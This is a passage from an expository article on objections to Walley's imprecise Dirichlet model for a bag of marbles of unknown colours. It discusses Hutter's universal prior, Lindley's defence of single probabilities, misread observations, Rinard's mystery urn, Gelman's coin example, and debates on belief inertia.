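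The universal prior favours simple hypotheses by giving a set of chances θ the weight 2^(−K(θ)), where K(θ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints θ. A chance of exactly 1/2 therefore gets far more weight than a chance with a long, patternless decimal expansion, and chances that no program can print get none.

To test for invariance, Hutter adds up the weights that the universal prior gives to all the detailed sets of chances that become θ when categories are merged. The total equals the weight that the prior gives to θ directly, up to a constant factor. If answers may differ by a constant factor, probabilities of 1/2 and 1/3 for red no longer conflict, so the impossibility argument does not rule out the universal prior.

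The factor can be large. It depends on which universal computer runs the programs, and Hutter considers a difference of 100 bits reasonable, which corresponds to a factor of about 10^30. In long sequences the draws eventually outweigh this factor, but Hutter concedes that predictions for short sequences can be arbitrary. A sequence of six marbles is very short, so the reconciliation guarantees almost nothing in Walley's problem. The proposed remedy is to include all of our scientific knowledge before the draws, which may well give good predictions but abandons the premise that the person knows nothing. Also, no program can compute the prior exactly.

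Hutter does identify a weakness that Walley's model shares with the uniform prior, which is that neither can confirm that every marble drawn will be red. A Dirichlet distribution with positive parameters gives zero probability to the chance of red being exactly 1, and Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero. After 100 red marbles and no others, Walley's model with s = 1 gives a probability between 0.09 and 1 that the next 1,000 will all be red. A prior that instead puts half its weight on a chance of exactly 1 and spreads the rest evenly gives a probability of 101/102, after the same draws, that all future marbles will be red.

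### Lindley's case for one number

Dennis Lindley, a subjective Bayesian statistician, objected to the whole approach rather than to particular answers. In *The Philosophy of Statistics* (2000), he calls Walley's 1991 book "a fine critique" of the axioms of probability but regards upper and lower probabilities as an unnecessary complication. He had never met a problem in which ordinary probability was inadequate and a pair of numbers fixed it. In his view, the spread of a single distribution already measures its precision.

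Lindley agrees with Walley that no proper sharp prior expresses complete ignorance, and supports this with a different example. Suppose someone knows only that a quantity is a positive whole number, and treats all values as equally probable. The probability of an even number is then 1/3 if the numbers are sorted into groups of two odd and one even, but 2/3 if they are sorted into groups of two even and one odd. Walley responds to such difficulties by giving up the single prior, whereas Lindley gives up the assumption of complete ignorance and challenges anyone to name "a real quantity about which they are truly ignorant".

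The challenge has some force against the bag of marbles. A person who hears that a bag contains coloured marbles knows that marbles come in a limited range of colours and that red is a common one. Such a person would hardly refuse to pay one cent for a ticket that pays $1 if a red marble is drawn, yet the interval from 0 to 1 requires them to refuse. This supports a narrower interval, but it does not show that the right answer is 0.2 rather than 0.15.

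Lindley measures uncertainty by comparison with an urn that holds a known number of balls, some of them red. A person's probability for any event is the proportion of red balls at which drawing a red one seems exactly as uncertain as the event. Lindley claims only that it makes sense to look for this proportion, not that people can always find it. Similarly, the moon has a distance even for someone who cannot measure it.

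Walley's position amounts to denying that there must be a proportion of red balls at which a person is indifferent between an urn and the unknown bag. Someone might prefer betting on an urn with 60 red balls in 100 to betting on the bag, prefer the bag to an urn with 5, and have no settled preference for the numbers in between. Lindley's view implies that this person has a preference but has not yet worked it out, while Walley's allows that there may be nothing more to work out, in which case the interval describes the person's opinion completely.

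## Objections to starting from a near-vacuous prior

A person can accept probability intervals and still object to starting with the interval from 0 to 1. If the set of priors contains every prior, no amount of data will narrow that interval. Walley avoided this by fixing the prior strength, s. Some critics argue that fixing s works only under ideal conditions, others that nothing justifies it, and others that 0 to 1 is the wrong opinion to start from.

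### Misread marbles

Walley's model assumes that the person sees every colour correctly. In 2005 Piatti and colleagues dropped that assumption. In their version each marble has a true colour, which nobody sees, and a recorded colour. The person knows how probable each record is for each true colour, and uses Walley's prior set for the chances of the true colours. They proved that if a marble of any colour can be recorded as any other colour, however small the probability, then the interval for the probability that the next marble truly has a given colour stays at 0 to 1 after any number of draws.

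Their smallest example has two colours, say red and blue, and two draws, both recorded as red, with s = 2. Let t be a member's starting probability for red. Without errors, the member gives red a probability of (2 + 2t)/4 on the next draw, so the interval is 0.5 to 1. Now suppose the person misreads either colour with probability ε. Three combinations of true colours could have produced the two records.

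| True colours of the two marbles | Weight | Probability that the next is truly red |
|---|---|---|
| Both red | (1 − ε)² × 2t(1 + 2t) | (2 + 2t)/4 |
| One red, one blue | 2ε(1 − ε) × 4t(1 − t) | (1 + 2t)/4 |
| Both blue | ε² × 2(1 − t)(3 − 2t) | 2t/4 |

The member's answer is the weighted average of the last column. As t approaches 0, the first two weights approach 0 but the third does not, so the answer approaches 0. As t approaches 1, all the weights except the first approach 0, so the answer approaches 1. The interval is therefore 0 to 1 for every ε between 0 and 1, but 0.5 to 1 when ε is exactly 0.

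This happens because some priors are so extreme that, under them, contrary draws are probably misreadings. Suppose the error rate is 1% and the prior probability of red is 1 in 10,000. After two red records, the probability that both were mistakes is about 0.75, and the probability that the next marble is red is only 0.12. If the prior probability of red is one in a million, the probability that the next marble is red is less than 0.002. After a longer run of red records, it would take a more extreme prior to produce the same effect, but Walley's set always contains one. Small errors barely affect a single moderate prior. With the uniform prior, a 1% error rate changes the probability that the next marble is red only from 0.75 to 0.747, which is why statisticians usually ignore small errors.

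Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009), in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, extended the result to every near-vacuous prior. They showed that if all possible contents of the bag give the records positive probability, whatever the prior set was vacuous about stays vacuous. In Walley's original model, a single blue marble rules out an all-red bag, which brings the upper probability of red below 1. Once errors are possible, no record rules out any possible contents of the bag. The same holds for a medical test that is sometimes wrong, where the unknown is the share of people with the disease, and for an instrument with normally distributed errors.

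Errors that affect only some colours do less harm. A colour's upper probability falls below 1 only after a record that the colour could never produce, and its lower probability rises above 0 only after a record that no other colour could produce. Suppose poor light makes blue and green easy to confuse, but red is unmistakable. After Walley's six draws, with s = 2, red keeps its interval of 0.125 to 0.375, while blue and green each get 0 to 0.875.

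Predicting the next record instead of the true colour doesn't solve the problem. With an error rate of 0.2, the chance of a red record must lie between 0.2 (if the bag has no red marbles) and 0.8 (if it has only red marbles). A prior set that respects those limits leaves the probability of a red record at 0.2 to 0.8, however many records the person sees. If the person instead applies Walley's formulas to the records and corrects for errors afterwards, the resulting probabilities can be negative. For example, with s = 2, ten records with no reds give a probability between −0.33 and −0.06 that the next marble is red.

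### Removing the extreme priors

A second example from Piatti and colleagues shows how extreme the troublesome priors are. The person has recorded 12 red marbles and 23 blue ones, with an error rate of 0.2 and s = 2. As t rises from 0, the probability that the next marble is red seems to level off at about 0.34. It climbs to 1 only when t exceeds 0.99999, so the upper probability of 1 comes entirely from priors at the very edge of the set.

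At the lower end, by contrast, the probability of red falls gradually towards 0 as t decreases, from about 0.26 at t = 0.5 to 0.14 at t = 0.1. Misreading alone would produce about 7 red records in 35 from a bag with no red marbles, which is not far below the 12 recorded. It is much less likely that an all-red bag would produce the 23 blue records.

The obvious remedy is to exclude the most extreme priors. In the example with two red records and a 1% error rate, keeping t between 0.01 and 0.99 gives an interval of 0.48 to 0.995, close to the interval of 0.5 to 1 without errors. In their 2009 paper, Piatti and colleagues suggest keeping every prior in the set at least a minimum distance from certainty, and report preliminary experiments in which learning resumed.

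The drawback is that the person's starting probabilities no longer range from 0 to 1, and someone has to choose how far from 0 and 1 the bounds should be. The 2009 paper concedes that this choice lacks a justification. Setting such bounds also conflicts with representation invariance. Suppose that no listed colour may have a starting probability below 0.01. The starting probability of "red or blue" then cannot be below 0.02 if the list separates the two colours, but it can be 0.01 if the list merges them.

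Most people who apply Walley's model ignore misreading, and the 2009 paper acknowledges that several of them have still obtained useful results, but leaves the explanation for further research. Part of the explanation may be that when errors are rare, as the figures above show, the error-free interval is close to the range that all but the most extreme priors give. Walley can't easily use that defence, because he judged a set of priors by how its bounds behave, and here the bounds fail.

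Moral (2012), in *Imprecise probabilities for representing ignorance about a parameter*, showed that prior near-ignorance is incompatible with his Strong Learning Principle, which applies whatever the link between the data and the chances. Mangili and Benavoli (2013), in *New Prior Near-ignorance Models on the Simplex*, contrast this principle with a weaker one that Walley's model satisfies. When the person sees the categories directly, the weaker principle requires every event's interval to stop being vacuous after enough draws and to close in on the observed frequency. Because the Strong Learning Principle conflicts with near-ignorance itself, changing the shape of the priors does not help. Mangili and Benavoli built three near-vacuous priors without Dirichlet distributions, and the 2009 theorem applies to those as well.

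### The mystery urn

In *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* (2013), the philosopher Susanna Rinard objects to the starting interval itself. She describes two urns, GREEN and MYSTERY. You know that GREEN holds only green marbles, and you know nothing about the colours in MYSTERY. You should surely be more confident of drawing green from GREEN than from MYSTERY. But on the usual reading of a prior set, you are more confident of one event than another only if every prior in the set gives the first a higher probability. If some prior gives green from MYSTERY a probability of 1, you cannot say that you are more confident of green from GREEN.

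Rinard names Walley's 1991 book among her targets, but this first argument does not apply to the imprecise Dirichlet model. The model's priors give green from MYSTERY probabilities that approach 1 but never reach it, so all of them make green more likely from GREEN. A third urn, with a million marbles that are all green except one, extends the argument to the model. The probability of drawing green from this urn is 0.999999. Some of Walley's priors give green from MYSTERY a higher probability than that, so they do not all make green more likely from the third urn than from MYSTERY.

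Rinard's argument applies to Walley's model before the first draw, although the problem looks smaller in Walley's betting terms. A person using the model would pay nearly the full dollar for a $1 ticket on the third urn and nothing for one on MYSTERY, so the prices do distinguish the two. But suppose that this person holds a ticket paying $10,000 if MYSTERY yields green, and someone offers to exchange it for the same prize on the third urn. The model does not commit them to accepting unless they also receive a cent, because under the worst prior in the set the exchange is worth almost minus one cent. Most people would swap without the extra cent. One blue marble from MYSTERY is enough to make the model favor the swap, since with s = 2 it lowers the upper probability of green to 2/3.

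Rinard's other argument concerns an urn in which either all the marbles are green or exactly a tenth of them are. If the probability of "all green" starts as the range 0 to 1, it stays there even after four billion green marbles are drawn. Three green marbles raise a prior of 1/2 to 1000/1001, but they raise a prior of one in a million only to about 0.001. The mechanism is the same as with misread marbles, because a green draw is possible under both hypotheses. The argument applies only to prior sets that are fully vacuous about the hypotheses themselves. Walley's set is not vacuous about "all green", because every member gives it probability 0.

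### A coin that matches the marble

Gelman (2006), in *The Boxer, the Wrestler, and the Coin Flip*, combines a fair coin with an event of unknown probability, which in his example is the result of a fight. The event can just as well be "the next marble is red". Someone tosses the coin, draws the marble and reports only that they match: the coin shows heads if the marble is red, and tails if it is not. A prior that gives red a probability r now gives heads the probability

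(r/2)/(r/2 + (1 − r)/2) = r.

If r ranges from 0 to 1, so does the new probability of heads, which was exactly 1/2 before the report.

Part of this is unobjectionable, because after the report heads and red are the same event for betting purposes and so must have the same probability. A Bayesian with a sharp probability of 1/3 for red would also move heads to 1/3. It is strange, though, that a report of "no match" also spreads the probability of heads over the whole interval, so the person knows in advance that any report will make a precise opinion imprecise.

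This can make free information unwelcome. Suppose the person will be able to pay 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin lands heads. Without the report, they buy it, because the expected gain is 10 cents under every prior in the set. After either report, the model no longer requires them to buy it.

The argument applies to Walley's model before any draw, because the model is then vacuous about red. It weakens as marbles are drawn. After Walley's six draws, with s = 2, the probability of heads moves to between 0.125 and 0.375 on a match, and to between 0.625 and 0.875 on a mismatch. The person then refuses the ticket after a match and buys it after a mismatch, which is better under every prior than buying it without the report.

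### Evidence that rules out no prior

Some philosophers defend sets of priors by appealing to evidence. Vallinder (2018), in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, attributes to James Joyce the view that a rational person's set contains all the priors compatible with the evidence and no others. Roger White stated a stricter version, in which the credences of a person who doesn't know the chances should cover every chance the evidence leaves open. For a coin of unknown bias, the credence in heads is then an interval from 0 to 1, and 500 heads in 1,000 flips do not narrow it. Joyce accepts this, writing that one "cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance".

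Joyce also mentioned a possible solution, without endorsing it. It leaves out priors that exclude whole ranges of chances and requires the starting probability to lie strictly between two limits, such as 0.1 and 0.9. Vallinder proved that this does not work, because for any data and any value between the limits, some permitted prior gives that value as its posterior probability. For example, after Walley's six draws, one of them red, a beta prior with mean 0.51 and strength 200 gives red a probability of (1 + 102)/206, which is exactly 1/2.

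Vallinder suggests limiting the ratio between the beta distribution's two parameters instead, but this only limits the mean. The prior's strength, s, remains unlimited, so the proposal fails by his own theorem. The theorem's proof depends on priors of unlimited strength, so it does not apply when s is fixed, as in Walley's model.

So Walley's model does not suffer from this belief inertia when the person sees the colours correctly. The objection applies to the reason for fixing s. Vallinder argues that a person who admits every prior compatible with the evidence will have an interval of 0 to 1 for any proposition that the evidence neither proves nor refutes. Any further restriction goes beyond the evidence, which is the fault Joyce found in sharp priors. Someone who justifies the initial interval of 0 to 1 by saying that there is no evidence to constrain it cannot then limit the imaginary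 draws to 2, because before the bag is opened there is no more reason to choose 2 than 200. One response Vallinder favours is to concede that the choice of priors is largely subjective. This suits Walley better than Joyce, since Walley defended his values of s by how the resulting intervals behave and did not derive them from the evidence.

### Replies on belief inertia

Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, argues that Joyce was wrong to seek the remedy in restrictions on individual priors. Rules of rationality can also apply to the set as a whole, just as a marching band can obey an order to fill a football field although no single player could. Many philosophers already hold that a rational person must be open to changing their mind. Moss extends this to sets, arguing that some sets that never respond to evidence are irrational even if each prior in them is acceptable.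 This fits the mathematics, because any single beta prior, however strong, eventually moves to the right answer, and only the unlimited set does not move.

Moss's reply gives Walley a reason, independent of evidence about the bag, to exclude the set of all priors. It does not select a value of s, because sets with s = 2 and s = 1,000 both allow eventual learning. It also makes the misreading theorem more serious because, if errors are possible, Walley's set breaks a rule that requires eventual learning.

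In *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability*, Peden keeps the demand that belief should reflect only the evidence but changes the method of updating, turning to the philosopher Henry Kyburg, who based probabilities on known frequencies and used no priors. The method starts with a range of 0 to 1, because a single marble is either red or not. Once a sample supports a narrower range for the frequency at a high enough level of confidence, the person provisionally accepts that range, which replaces 0 to 1 because it is more precise. At the 95% confidence level, Walley's six draws could support the Clopper–Pearson interval for red, 0.0042 to 0.641.

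This avoids inertia, but only by giving up Bayes' rule as the general method of updating, and with it the simple link between present probabilities and bets that depend on later evidence. The person must also choose a confidence level, which affects the interval's width much as s does in Walley's model. Peden admits that the departure from Bayes' rule is a concern, and suggests that followers of Kyburg might sometimes use sets of priors as a convenient approximation.

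A further reply is that simplicity, like evidence, is a good ground for excluding a prior. A hypothesis on which the sun stops rising tomorrow needs an extra mechanism, so it deserves less weight even before anyone collects data. Similarly, a prior that gives red a probability of 0.999999 in an unknown bag favours one colour without any reason. Such principles would support a range narrower than 0 to 1, though they leave its ends vague. Rinard, who sees false precision in exact endpoints as well as in sharp probabilities, would let an interval such as 0.00001 to 0.99999 exclude the numbers outside it without endorsing all the numbers inside. A Bayesian like Lindley could ask why, if judgement is good enough to narrow the interval, it cannot narrow it to a single number.

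This reply has a particular drawback for Walley, because de Cooman and colleagues' result implies that anyone who starts with a narrower range for a colour has to give up symmetry or representation invariance.
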